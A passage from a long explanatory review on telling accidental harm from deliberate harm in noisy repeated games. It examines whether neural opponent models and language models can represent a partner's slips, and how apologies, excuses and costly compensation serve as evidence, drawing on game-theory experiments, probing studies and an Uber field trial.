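where d is the chance of seeing a defection in any one round. After one defection, this comes to 52% at 5% noise, 49.7% at 10% and 29% at 15%. The fuller test can therefore excuse one defection at the lowest noise level and none at the other two:

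| Noise level | Two-hypothesis test, recalculated | Fuller test, recalculated | Fuller test, as the appendix gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 15% | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Mahadew and Shock state that the two tests never differ by more than one defection and agree wherever cooperation survives, but on these figures the tests differ at every noise level. At 15% noise, after one defection in five rounds, the two-hypothesis test gives a 98% probability that the other player meant to cooperate throughout, while the fuller test gives 29%. The agents do seem less able to excuse a slip as noise increases, as the condition for a single defection also implies.

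The role of p⁵ is doubtful too. It closely matches the observed rates of cooperation at all three noise levels, but Mahadew and Shock caution that three points cannot establish the relationship. If it were right, agents that plan further ahead should cooperate less. With the value of p learned at 10% noise, 0.907, p¹⁰ is 0.38, yet agents in the trial games cooperated with each other in 74% of rounds whether they planned three, five or ten rounds ahead. To fit that result, the ten-round planners would have needed to learn a p of about 0.97. The feedback between retaliation and falling expectations explains the collapse without this extra assumption.

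The model also leaves out useful evidence about retaliation. It predicts the other player's next intention from what both players meant to do in the last round, although Tit for Tat responds to what they actually did. Suppose the agent always means to cooperate with Tit for Tat. Tit for Tat then defects by accident in a proportion ε(1 − ε) of rounds, and in an equal proportion it deliberately retaliates because the agent's previous move was flipped. A defection is therefore equally likely to be a slip or retaliation, whatever the noise level. The agent sees its own executed moves, so it could tell the two apart by checking whether it had just defected by accident. If it had, the other player's defection was deliberate but not hostile, and the agent could accept it and keep cooperating, as Contrite Tit for Tat does.

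## Whether neural opponent models can represent an accident

Mahadew and Shock argue that an agent whose state contains only executed moves "structurally cannot form the hypothesis" that its partner meant to cooperate but slipped, and that it therefore retaliates too often. If this were true of every agent that sees only executed moves, robot B could never learn to tell a worn brake from sabotage by watching robot A.

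### What the claim assumes

The argument assumes that an agent's choices depend only on its state, and that the state contains only the last executed moves. An agent can represent an accident only if something inside it differs between a defection its partner chose and one its partner didn't choose. Both defections produce the same executed move and therefore the same state, so such an agent can't represent an accident.

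This is correct for an agent without memory. Suppose one partner defects after 50 cooperative rounds and another after 50 rounds of defection. If the agent cooperated in the last round both times, it is in the same state and must respond to both partners the same way.

A memoryless learner can't tell which defections were accidents, but it won't necessarily retaliate too much. Generous Tit for Tat looks only at its partner's last move, and it forgives a third of all defections. A memoryless learner could acquire a similar habit if most of the defections it met in training were accidents. It would then respond to every defection as if it were typical of those in training.

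The argument fails for an agent with memory. Mahadew and Shock's own agent also observes only executed moves, but it uses them to keep a running probability of what its partner intends. A recurrent neural network could do the same calculation in its hidden state, a set of numbers it passes from each step to the next. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, could also do it, because it can read the whole history at every step.

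The calculation may need only one number in the hidden state, the logarithm of the odds that the partner is hostile. In the opening section, 10% of agents were hostile and noise flipped 5% of moves. With those figures, the number starts at −2.2, rises by 2.9 with each defection and falls by 2.9 with each cooperative move. After ten cooperative moves and one defection, it is about −29, so the partner is almost certainly friendly and the defection was almost certainly accidental.

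Mahadew and Shock's claim therefore applies to one design, not to learning agents in general. But a network that can represent accidents may still not learn to, and in some cases the moves it observes don't contain the information it would need.

### Three agents with the same record

Suppose B watches a partner that defects in 10% of rounds. By the formula in the previous section, the rate of defection is d = εp + (1 − ε)(1 − p), where ε is the noise level and p is the probability that the partner means to cooperate. Very different partners give d = 10%:

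| Noise level | Rounds in which the partner means to cooperate | Defections that are slips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 94.4% | 47% |
| 0% | 90% | 0% |

If errors and choices are both independent from round to round, each of these partners behaves like a coin that lands on "defect" 10% of the time. A particular record of n rounds with k defections has the same probability for all three:

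$$0.1^k \times 0.9^{\,n-k}$$

A million more rounds would not help B choose between them. This is a small example of what Armstrong and Mindermann proved about motives and errors in general. Still, if noise flips fewer than half of all moves, the noise level cannot be higher than the rate of defection, so B can use the record to rule out 15% noise, but not any level from 0% to 10%.

More complicated opponents can cause the same problem. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) tested language models against programmed opponents that hold beliefs about the other player. They note that when an observer doesn't know an opponent's type or settings, several hidden states may fit the same finite record.

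### Evidence that would separate them

If B knows the noise level is 5%, only the middle row of the table fits. B then knows that 47% of the defections are slips, but not which ones. As long as errors and choices are independent, every defection has the same 47% chance of being an accident.

Persistence can help with individual defections. Suppose that a partner's intentions to defect come in hostile spells that last five rounds on average, while slips remain independent. Each partner below still defects in 10% of rounds overall:

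| Partner | Chance of defection after one defection | After two in a row |
|---|---|---|
| No hostile spells, 10% slips | 10% | 10% |
| Hostile spells, 5% slips | 44% | 72% |
| Hostile spells, no slips | 80% | 80% |

A partner with shorter spells and no slips could also defect 44% of the time after one defection. But it would still defect 44% of the time after two, so a long enough record would distinguish the two partners. The method relies on knowing that intentions persist and slips don't. A worn brake can fail repeatedly, and B would then mistake a run of brake failures for a hostile spell.

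B can also watch how the partner behaves after a collision. Suppose a careful robot that has hit a stack by accident drives slowly on its next trip, which cuts its chance of another collision from 10% to 1%. A robot that hits stacks on purpose in 10% of its trips continues at the same rate. If each robot had 100 collisions, B would expect the careful one to collide again on the next trip after one of them, and the other robot after ten. This evidence exists only if the careful robot notices that it has hit something.

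A developer who controls the training environment can provide labels that record what each agent intended. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) does this in the cooking game Overcooked, training a network to predict intentions such as picking up an onion from labels the environment supplies. Labels for slips would let B's network learn the noise level and any visible signs of a slip, such as skid marks. If there are no such signs and everything is independent, even perfect labels would teach the network only that 47% of defections are slips.

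### What a network can learn from prediction alone

Developers often have no labels and train a network only to predict what comes next. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) studied what such a network learns about hidden causes by training transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves between hidden states and produces a visible symbol at each step, much as a partner with changing intentions produces a series of moves.

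An ideal observer of the symbols keeps a belief state, which gives a probability to each hidden state. After seeing symbol x, it updates its belief state η to η′:

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

Each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability of producing x while moving from one hidden state to another, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The update combines Bayes' rule with the chance that the hidden state has changed.

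One of the processes had three hidden states and three symbols. Its belief states form a fractal when plotted as points in a triangle. Shai and colleagues used linear regression to map 64 numbers inside the trained transformer to belief states, and the same fractal appeared. It emerged gradually during training. A regression fitted to 20% of the data still worked on the other 80%, and the pattern collapsed when they shuffled which belief state belonged to which sequence. The network had learned to encode probabilities of states it never saw, although it was trained only to predict the next symbol.

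Another process repeatedly produced two random bits followed by a third that depended on both. Many of its 36 belief states lead to the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. Distances between the network's encoded states matched distances between the correct belief states (R² = 0.95) much more closely than they matched distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31), so the network had kept distinctions that would matter only for later symbols.

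To predict the partner with hostile spells and 5% slips well, a network similarly has to encode intentions, by tracking something equivalent to the probability that the partner is in a hostile spell. After a long run of cooperation, a single defection has an 81% chance of being a slip, and the partner has a 20% chance of defecting next. If the partner does defect again, that second defection has only a 21% chance of being a slip, and the chance of a third defection rises to 62%.

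When errors and choices are independent, encoding intentions doesn't improve a network's predictions. Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same process, and they expect networks to encode only the smallest one. For each of the three partners that defect 10% of the time at random, the smallest model has a single state. By their argument, a network could predict such a partner as well as possible and still contain nothing that corresponds to "meant to cooperate". A network trained on prediction learns about intentions only when they affect what it will observe later.

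Shai and colleagues used small processes, with three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. They did not test whether the network used its encoded beliefs to calculate the next ones.

### A network that predicted the effects of false beliefs

The false inventory is a different kind of accident from a slip, and an earlier experiment is more relevant to it. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) built an observer network called ToMnet. One part summarises how an agent behaved in past episodes, another summarises the current episode, and a third uses both summaries to predict what the agent will do. ToMnet learned from behaviour in small grid worlds and had no access to the agents' goals or internal workings.

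In one experiment, each agent preferred one of four objects but had to visit another location before collecting it. It could see only a 5×5 area around itself. When it reached the required location, there was a 10% chance that the four objects would swap places. If they swapped out of its sight, the agent headed back to where its object had been, because its information was out of date.

ToMnet's input included the whole grid and the swaps, but it predicted that agents would respond much less to distant swaps than to nearby ones. It had therefore learned to distinguish its own input from what the agent could see, though not sharply enough, and it overestimated the effect of distant swaps. The same pattern appeared when Rabinowitz and colleagues left all swaps out of the training data. A similar network given observations of the warehouse might predict that A's wrong inventory will lead it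 to drive into B's crates, provided that the training data showed how inventories guide robots.

Predicting the result of a false belief is easier than reporting the belief. To get explicit reports from ToMnet, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the agents to state where they thought each object was, then used those statements as labels. They acknowledge that real-world observers rarely have such direct access to others' beliefs.

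ToMnet's agents also executed every move they chose, so the experiment did not test how ToMnet handles slips. Mahadew and Shock likewise point out that ToMnet does not separate execution noise from intent. ToMnet only observed the agents and never had to choose a response to one whose mistake had harmed it.

### What researchers have found inside acting agents

Researchers look for such knowledge inside an agent that does act by training a probe on its internal activations. The probe is a simple model, usually linear, that learns to predict a quantity hidden from the agent but known to the researchers, while the agent stays unchanged. In an early example, *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018) reports that a linear probe predicted with 50–70% accuracy which landmark another agent would end up at. The probe worked best on the first hidden layer, and the network's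 output contained no such information.

In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) investigated when such knowledge develops. They trained recurrent networks to play Overcooked with partners who worked at different speeds on two tasks, preparing ingredients and serving soup. Each network could assign its partner to either task. It was rewarded only for the team's output, and the training included no objective for modelling the partner.

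They then probed the networks' hidden states during games with 46 partners. At the start of a game, the probes estimated the partner's speeds no better than probes trained on random data, but they became more accurate as the game went on. They were most accurate for networks trained with varied partners, and much less accurate for networks that could not choose the partner's task.

These networks tracked speed, not intent, but the result suggests what B would need in order to learn about accidents. If B can only guard its stack after a collision, training does little to reward it for learning what caused the collision. If B can also request a brake repair, which would stop accidental collisions but not sabotage, training rewards it for telling the two apart.

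A probe may also succeed by using information that was easy to read in the input, so researchers need a baseline. *IRumAI* (2026) tests whether a network trained to play Indian rummy tracks its opponent's hidden cards. The baseline treats every card whose location is unknown as equally likely to be in the opponent's hand. Over 6,000 games, the probe's 13 most likely guesses included 9.9 percentage points more of the opponent's cards than the baseline did. The network had apparently learned something from the cards the opponent picked up and discarded. However, a hidden card is easier to study than an intention because the game records exactly where the card is.

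*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) probed three language models, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss, as they played games with hidden information. In some of these games, the opponent chose between two actions with fixed probabilities. Probes read those probabilities from the models' activations more accurately than the models stated them when asked. But a linear predictor that used only the visible history did almost as well as the probes, since counting the opponent's past actions gives a close estimate of its strategy.

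The same kind of predictor stayed near chance at identifying which of two types the opponent was, so the models' activations must have contained more than the raw history in that task. The probes identified the type with over 75% accuracy for the larger models when this only required comparing the opponent's moves with two described strategies. Accuracy fell below 65% when each type had separate strategies for two kinds of round. Recognising a slip also takes more than one step, because the model has to estimate the partner's habits and then weigh a departure from them against the noise level.

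None of these probes tested for a difference between what another agent chose and what it did. The matrix games of Sobotka and colleagues could not have revealed one, because the opponents chose independently each round, which makes accidental actions impossible to distinguish from intended ones.

A direct test could use the partner with hostile spells and 5% slips. The experimenter would record every intended move, train a recurrent network on the executed moves alone, and probe it for the intention behind each defection. The probe would have to beat an equally simple predictor using the raw history. A second partner with independent choices would serve as a control. Nobody can classify that partner's defections with more than 53% accuracy on average, so a probe that did better would mean the recorded intentions had leaked into the data.

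### Encoding a belief without acting on it

A successful probe shows that a model contains information, but not that the information affects what the agent does. Sobotka and colleagues tested whether it does by adding the direction found by the probe to a model's activations, to mimic a different belief about its opponent. In the matrix games, the model's choices moved towards those that fitted the new belief in about 70% of trials, where chance would be 50%, so the beliefs did influence its choices, but unreliably.

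The models mostly failed to use the belief that the probe found. Choosing the best response to that belief would have earned more points than the model's own play in about 95% of games. For Llama 3.1, it would have captured 96% of the improvement possible from knowing the opponent's true strategy.

B might retaliate even if its network encodes a high probability that A slipped, much as players in the trembling-hand game knowingly punished unlucky rolls.

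Xie and colleagues found a different weakness in OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The model played a game in which a seeker tries to match the opponent's choice and a hider tries to avoid it. Its opponents were programmed with beliefs about what the other player would do, so the researchers could check the model's reports of those beliefs. When GPT-5.4 reported an opponent's belief from the history, its mean squared error was 0.027, worse than the 0.013 it would have scored by always answering 50%. But when the researchers gave it the correct belief, it chose the best action in 96% of 54 decisions, compared with 67% when it relied on its own reports.

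The first result suggests that models have trouble using beliefs, and the second that they have trouble forming them. The results may disagree partly because the studies measured beliefs differently. Xie and colleagues scored written reports, and Sobotka and colleagues found that written reports were usually less accurate than what a probe could decode from the same model. The models and games also differed. When Sobotka and colleagues wrote the decoded beliefs into the prompt, the models changed their choices considerably but did not consistently earn more. Telling a model that its partner probably slipped therefore may not improve its response.

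Good play is also weak evidence that a model represents accidents. In the hide-and-seek game, every forecast above 50% leads to the same choice, so a model can play well with poor estimates. In the prisoner's dilemma, a network may forgive an accidental defection because it forgives a third of all defections. An experimenter could check this by showing a network identical moves and changing only the information it receives about noise. If the network represents accidents and uses that representation, it should retaliate more when told that no moves can be flipped. A network that forgives at a fixed rate would respond the same way in both cases.

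### When a learned model treats harm as hostile by default

Even if a network learns how often friendly and hostile agents defect, and combines those rates as Bayes' rule requires, it can learn to attribute a harmful act to intent unless it has strong evidence otherwise. Four features of its training or design could produce this hostile default.

**Training without errors.** If no moves are flipped in training, friendly partners never defect. After 1,000 cooperative rounds with friendly partners, a learner that adds one imaginary cooperation and one imaginary defection to its counts estimates their defection rate at about 0.1%. If it then meets a population where 10% of agents are hostile and 5% of moves are flipped, it concludes after one defection that the partner is 99% likely to be hostile, when the correct figure is 68%. Training for 10,000 rounds raises its estimate to 99.9%, so more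 experience of the same kind makes the error worse. A real network might also behave erratically, because it was never trained on a friendly partner that had just defected.

*Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017) provides a partial test. The study used automated search to train strategies against more than 170 opponents. Some strategies were trained with a 5% chance that a move was flipped, and others without noise. In a tournament with 5% noise, Au and Nau's noise-detecting program came first. Two strategies trained with noise came second and third, but the next three had been trained without it and finished ahead of another trained with noise.

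Training without noise was thus less of a handicap than the calculation suggests, probably in part because many opponents chose some moves at random. Training against a mostly cooperative opponent that occasionally defects at random is much like training against one that slips. The tournament also measured points, not judgments of intent, so a strategy could have scored well by being forgiving in general.

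Noise in training doesn't guarantee leniency either. In *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021), a program learned by trial and error against an opponent that played Grim, an unforgiving strategy, with a 1% error rate. The program learned to play Grim too when it weighted future points heavily, and to defect constantly when it gave them little weight. Forgiving would have earned it little because its opponent didn't forgive. To learn leniency, a program needs to experience errors with partners that reward it for overlooking them.

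A network learns its prior from the agents it is trained on. Rabinowitz and colleagues tested this with agents that moved at random, some strongly preferring one direction and others much less predictable. A ToMnet trained on one kind made worse predictions about the other. If half of B's training partners were hostile, B would likewise assign a 95% probability to hostility after a first defection, even in a warehouse where the correct probability is 68%.

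A network with memory would soon recover from this bad prior. Starting at 50% instead of 10% adds 2.2 to the log odds, and one cooperative move subtracts 2.9, so the prior matters most in short encounters.

A network that retains only the last move can't benefit from that correction. It gives a 68% probability of hostility after every defection, including a slip by a partner that has cooperated for months. But short memory makes hostility the default prediction only if enough of the defections in training are deliberate. If only 1% of agents are hostile, the probability falls to 16%, and the network classifies every defector as probably not hostile, even one that always defects.

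Mon-Williams and colleagues found that a network without memory did worse at assigning tasks to its partners, although this concerned skill rather than intent. Including a long history in the input doesn't ensure that a model will use all of it. In the language models that Sobotka and colleagues studied, opponents' moves from the middle of a game were harder to decode than the first and last ones, and the models' beliefs changed too little in response to later evidence. A model could therefore receive a partner's good record as input and still give it too little weight.

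**More noise in use than in training.** Suppose every partner always means to cooperate but noise flips 10% of their moves, so every defection is an accident. A network that assumes the noise level from its training, ε₀, has to attribute the extra defections to choice. The share of defections that it attributes to slips is

$$\frac{\varepsilon_0\,(1 - d - \varepsilon_0)}{(1 - 2\varepsilon_0)\,d}$$

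with d = 10%. If the network trained with 5% noise, it judges 53% of these accidents to be deliberate. If it trained with 1% noise, it judges 91% of them to be deliberate. More data does not correct this, because the wrong explanation fits the record as well as the right one.

*Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) found, in a loosely related experiment, that AI agents trained in clean environments lost much of their improvement when the environment became noisy, while agents trained with noise held up better and also improved in clean environments. The experiment supports the general worry about a mismatch, but it doesn't support the figures above because its noise came from imperfect environments rather than an opponent's slips.

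The evidence for the four conditions is uneven:

| Condition | What researchers have tested | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Training without errors | Scores in a noisy tournament, with mixed results (Harper and colleagues) | That the network reads slips as deliberate |
| Many defectors in training | A learned prior fits the training population and predicts others worse (Rabinowitz and colleagues) | That a hostile population teaches a hostile prior |
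| Short memory | Networks without memory adapt less well to a partner's skills (Mon-Williams and colleagues) | That they misjudge a reliable partner's slips |
| More noise in use than in training | Agents trained without noise lose much of their gain in noisy environments (*Learning to Act under Noise*) | That they blame the extra errors on intent |

Varied training may reduce several of these problems at once. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on a mixture of predictable and unpredictable agents, and it learned to allow for both kinds in its initial predictions and to adjust them after observing an agent's behavior. A developer could similarly vary the noise level and the share of hostile partners during training.

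It might also help to state the noise level in only some of the training games. Xie and colleagues tried something similar with Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller language model that had learned to predict opponents from a description of their type and settings. They trained it further with the description left out of half the examples, which reduced its error by 32% when it later predicted opponents from their moves alone. The method could work for noise only where slips and choices leave different patterns in the record. If a partner's errors and choices are both independent, B would still need to get the noise level from another source.

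## Apologies, excuses and compensation as evidence

After a collision, A can also explain itself, as the German soldier did when he apologised for the Prussian artillery in the trench story from the opening section. Au and Nau, who took the story from Axelrod, think the British believed him because his unit had been keeping the peace.

His situation also made him credible. The Germans had to take cover from the shells too, which suggests they didn't know what was coming, and he exposed himself again to speak.

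A rough calculation shows how much the unit's record matters. Suppose a unit that had nothing to do with the salvo apologises half the time, and a unit that arranged it apologises a quarter of the time, hoping to avoid retaliation. An apology then halves the odds that the unit was responsible. If the British had thought there was a 10% chance that the unit was responsible, the apology lowers it to about 5%. If the unit had been sniping all week and they had thought the chance was 60%, the apology lowers it only to about 43%.

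Axelrod treated the trenches as a prisoner's dilemma. Joanne Gowa disputed this in a 1986 review, as did a post on Good Authority, a political science site. The dispute affects how much the story can teach B, because people have less reason to lie when their interests agree. If infantrymen on both sides mainly wanted to stay alive and gained nothing by shooting, the German had little to gain from a false apology. A does have something to gain from one, because its contractor profits when B is delayed.

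An agent that has caused harm can offer an excuse, an apology, compensation, or some combination of these. An excuse denies that the agent intended the harm or could have controlled it ("my brake failed"). An apology accepts fault ("I should have measured the gap"). Compensation gives the victim something of value, such as an hour of A's labour to rebuild the stack. The German, for example, said he was sorry, but most of his message was an excuse.

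### Excuses in a noisy game

In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017) let players state which move they had intended. Their 312 participants in Nottingham played the noisy game from the Harvard experiment, again with an error rate of 1/8. Cooperating gave the partner either 1.5 or 2 times what it cost the player. In half of the sessions, each player had to send a message with every move, saying which move they had chosen. Messages were free, arrived without errors and could be false. The partner saw the message beside the executed move.

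The table shows how often players meant to cooperate:

| Benefit ÷ cost | First round, no messages | First round, messages | All rounds, no messages | All rounds, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 39% | 28% | 25% | 21% |
| 2 | 47% | 60% | 33% | 44% |

Messages reliably increased cooperation at the higher ratio. At the lower ratio they may have reduced it, although the fall in the first round was borderline (p = .063) and the overall fall could easily be due to chance. Arechar and colleagues tentatively suggest that "I meant to cooperate" isn't believable when players have little selfish reason to cooperate. In the earlier experiment by Rand and colleagues, where players saw their partner's real intentions, cooperation was higher at the lower ratio too.

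Most messages were honest, with 78% matching the intended move at the higher ratio and 68% at the lower one. But 92% of players at the higher ratio and 98% at the lower one lied at least once, and in nearly every lie the player claimed to have cooperated after choosing to defect.

A player who saw a defection and read that it was an accident should therefore have been sceptical. At the higher ratio, players honestly reported an intention to cooperate in 44% of moves and falsely claimed one in about 22%. Noise turned an eighth of the honest moves into defections, while seven-eighths of the dishonest moves came out as defections, making up 5.5% and about 19% of all moves respectively. By this arithmetic, roughly 22% of the claimed accidents were real. Arechar and colleagues measured 24% at the higher ratio and only 8% at the lower one.

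The excuse still had some value as evidence. Without messages, the same arithmetic gives only a 10% chance that a defection at the higher ratio was accidental.

Players also took the partner's record into account. At the higher ratio, they cooperated 33% of the time after a partner defected and claimed an accident. The rate was 52% if the partner had cooperated and said so in the round before, and 16% if the partner had made the same excuse in both rounds. When a partner with a good previous round admitted defecting, players cooperated 29% of the time, so the excuse seems to have helped. The effect of the record is harder to isolate, because cooperative players are more likely to have had cooperative partners.

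An excuse is more convincing when the listener can check it. In a column for VoxEU, the economist Benjamin Ho calls "it wasn't my fault" perhaps the least effective kind of apology because it is the easiest to say, but adds that it could work with proof that is hard to fake. Readings from the sensor on A's brake are such proof if the warehouse owner controls the sensor, but a log that A can edit is little better than A's word.

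### Apologies when intent is already clear

Fischbacher and Utikal (2010) let people who had harmed another participant write their own messages. An apology was the most common message, even when sending it cost money. When the offender's intention was ambiguous, victims were less likely to punish offenders who apologised than those who stayed silent. After a clearly intentional offence, an apology strongly increased punishment.

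Bayes' rule explains part of this. If the victim already knows that the harm was deliberate, an apology can't make an accident more probable. This explains why an apology would have no effect, but not the extra punishment. Victims may have taken the apology as a second attempt to exploit them.

### How a payment can separate two kinds of agent

Suppose B is deciding whether to keep working with A after a collision. Continued cooperation is worth 10 to A if A is well-meaning, but only 4 if A plans to defect again, because B will leave after the next offence.

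If an apology is free, both kinds of agent will offer one and B learns nothing. If B will stay only for a payment of 6, the two agents act differently. B's staying is worth 10 to the well-meaning agent, so it pays and is still 4 better off than if B had left. It is worth only 4 to the other agent, which would lose 2 by paying and so refuses. Any payment between 4 and 10 separates them in this way.

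Ohtsubo and Watanabe (2009), in *Do sincere apologies need to be costly?*, express the condition as

$$b_e < a < b_c \cdot \frac{w}{1-w}$$

where a is the cost of the apology, b<sub>e</sub> is the gain from exploiting the victim once, b<sub>c</sub> is the gain from a round of cooperation, and w is the probability of another round. The fraction w/(1 − w) is the expected number of future rounds. If b<sub>e</sub> is 4, b<sub>c</sub> is 2 and w is 5/6, the agents can expect five more rounds, which gives the limits of 4 and 10.

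If w falls to 2/3, they can expect only two more rounds. Future cooperation is then worth only 4 to the well-meaning agent, and no payment can distinguish the two kinds of agent. A robot about to leave the warehouse therefore cannot prove its good faith by paying compensation.

A payment is also better evidence about how A will act next than about whether it did the harm on purpose. Ohtsubo and Watanabe assume that a sincere apologiser either did the harm by accident or did it on a whim and now regrets it. In both cases, the apologiser pays because it values its relationship with this particular victim. A robot that hit the stack on purpose and then decided that it needed B's cooperation would pay as readily as one whose brake had failed, so B would still need to check the brake to find out which had happened.

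### Wealth, accident rates and who pays

The example assumes that a given payment hurts every contractor equally. Suppose one contractor is rich enough that each unit it pays hurts half as much, and another is poor enough that each unit hurts twice as much. The rich contractor will pay up to 8 even if it plans to harm B again, while the poor one will pay only up to 5 even if it means well. No single price then separates contractors with good intentions from those with bad ones. B could set a price in proportion to each contractor's wealth, but only if it knows how wealthy each one is.

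Frequent accidents can also make a well-meaning robot look like an exploiter. Suppose the robot gains nothing from its collisions and must pay 6 after each one. If it accidentally collides in 10% of rounds, it can expect half a collision in the next five rounds, at a cost of 3. Staying is then worth 7 instead of 10, so it will pay the 6. If it collides in 20% of rounds, it can expect one collision and staying is worth only 4, so it refuses to pay, as an exploiter would.

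Even with these problems, a payment can be useful evidence. Suppose that 90% of well-meaning agents pay and 20% of hostile ones do. If the probability of hostility starts at 68%, as in the opening section, a payment lowers it to 32% and a refusal raises it to 94%.

The cost also has to affect whoever decides what A does. If the contractor pays for damage from a fund that A's software never takes into account, the payment may be evidence that the contractor wants to keep working with B, but it is weak evidence about how A will drive in the future.

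### Experiments on costly apologies

Ohtsubo and Watanabe tested whether people judge costly apologies to be more sincere. In their first experiment, participants imagined that somebody had wronged them and then apologised, with or without a gift. A gift also benefits the victim, who might rate the apology more highly just for that reason. The second experiment therefore used costs that did not benefit the victim, such as cancelling a part-time job to apologise sooner.

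In the third experiment, which used real money, participants were told that a partner, who was fictitious, had given them 200 of 1,000 yen and kept the rest. The partner then sent an apology, which was either free or required a fee that did not go to the participant. In all three experiments, people found the costly apology more sincere. In the third, those who received one also refrained from sending a complaint.

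These results show that people respond to the cost of an apology, but not that they were right to. In the third experiment, the partner plainly chose the unfair split, so the experiment concerned regret for a deliberate act and didn't test whether a costly apology persuades people that a harm was accidental.

Free apologies can also work. In *Apologies as Signals*, Ho (2012) tested his theory of apologies with a variant of the trust game, in which one player decides whether to rely on another who may not reciprocate. He found that communication mattered in broadly the way the theory predicts. Ohtsubo and Watanabe, who cite his results from before publication, report that free apologies helped and that how much an apology cost made no significant difference. Of two other repeated-game studies they mention, one found little benefit from free apologies and the other found a small benefit, with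 costly apologies doing better.

One explanation is that words can indirectly disadvantage the speaker. If A admits that it misjudges narrow gaps, B may stop letting it use them. A well-meaning robot that really is bad at narrow gaps loses little, whereas a saboteur loses its best opportunities. Another possibility is that people punish false apologies later. Ohtsubo and Watanabe doubt that this threat is credible, since a victim who accepts an apology that required no sacrifice has just shown that they are reluctant to punish.

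### Late Uber rides

*Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2019) reports the largest test, a field experiment on 1.5 million Uber customers whose rides had arrived much later than estimated, usually by at least 10 to 15 minutes. An hour after the ride, Uber sent most of them an e-mail containing a basic apology, an admission of fault, a promise to do better or no apology, with or without a $5 coupon. A control group received nothing.

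The table gives the estimated change in later spending compared with the control group, after subtracting any discounts:

| E-mail | 7 days, no coupon | 7 days, coupon | 84 days, no coupon | 84 days, coupon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic apology | +0.7% | +1.5% | −0.9% | +0.9% |
| Admission of fault | +0.6% | +1.3% | −0.6% | +1.1% |
| Promise to do better | −0.2% | +0.8% | −1.4% | −0.6% |
| No apology | (control) | +1.5% | (control) | +0.8% |

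The standard errors are between 0.5 and 0.8 percentage points, so many of these figures are compatible with no effect. Over the first week, a coupon without an apology did as well as a coupon with one. When Halperin and colleagues combined the three kinds of apology, they found that apologies without a coupon had reduced spending by day 84. But customers opened only about 30% of the e-mails, so the experiment was a weak test of the wording.

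The coupon cost Uber money and gave the customer a discount, so its effect need not have come from what it signalled. Halperin and colleagues compared it with $5 coupons that Uber sent at random times, and found that coupons sent after a late ride had a more positive effect on spending. However, customers could use the random coupons several times within a week. Because the researchers subtracted discounts from spending, that difference alone could have made the random coupons look worse. An experiment at Via, another ride company, also found that coupons increased spending after a bad ride but not at random times.

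Compensation can look like a bribe if it comes with conditions. Halperin and colleagues cite a study of an auction website in which a seller offered customers money to change a bad rating. Apologizing without offering money was more effective at getting ratings changed.

Repeated apologies were less effective at Uber. After a second late ride, another apology with a coupon made no significant difference. After a third late ride, customers who received a third apology and coupon spent less than those who had received only two apologies. Halperin and colleagues suggest that customers take an apology as a promise that the problem won't happen again. An observer could reasonably take A's apologies the same way, in which case a third "accident" after two apologies suggests that A either didn't mean them or can't do what it promised.

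They also found that apologies with coupons were least effective after moderately late rides. They explain this by saying that moderate lateness suggests a bad firm, while extreme lateness suggests weather or traffic, but their illustration doesn't support this. In it, delays for good and bad firms follow bell curves of equal width, with bad firms later on average, so a longer delay is always stronger evidence of a bad firm. If good firms average no delay, bad firms average 10 minutes and both have a standard deviation of 10 minutes, a 10-minute delay is 1.6 times as likely from a bad firm as from a good one, and a 30-minute delay is 12 times as likely. The explanation needs a separate source of long delays that affects both firms equally often, just as B needed a separate slip term to avoid reading every serious collision as hostile.

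### How much an apology has to cost when agents can repeat it

An agent that can apologise after every offence may offend deliberately and give compensation each time. Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2015), in *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, studied this problem in a simulated population of 100 players, in which more successful strategies spread by imitation.

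Before a game, one player can propose that both cooperate in every round. A player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the partner 2. Games last ten rounds on average, and noise sometimes flips a move. Without apologies, a player who defects, even by accident, gives the partner 4 points and the agreement ends. The most successful players propose agreements and keep them, but defect for the rest of the game once an agreement breaks.

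With apologies added to the model, a player who defects can pay the partner an amount γ, and the partner forgives the defection and continues the agreement. The partner doesn't try to infer whether the defection was deliberate. A player who defects on purpose in every round saves the cost of cooperating, which is 1, but pays γ. Compared with cooperating, that player gains 0.5 a round if γ is 0.5 and loses 0.5 a round if γ is 1.5.

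The simulation results fit this reasoning. When γ was below the cost of cooperating, players who agreed to cooperate but then repeatedly defected and apologised came to dominate, and there was less cooperation than without apologies. When γ was higher, the most successful players cooperated, paid γ when they defected by mistake, and forgave partners who did the same. They did best when γ was between 1 and 4. With 10% noise, they remained dominant until γ reached about 7. Above that, players again did better by ending the agreement and retaliating.

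The minimum γ is slightly higher against cheats who accept agreements but never propose them, because proposing lowers a player's payoff by 0.25. In a game without noise, γ must exceed 1.19 for honest proposers to have the advantage over these cheats.

Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues also let players choose how much to offer and how much to demand. Players who demanded more than they offered did badly, and successful players settled on payments in the same range as before. Honest players lost little overall from these payments, because two partners who make mistakes equally often pay each other about the same amount.

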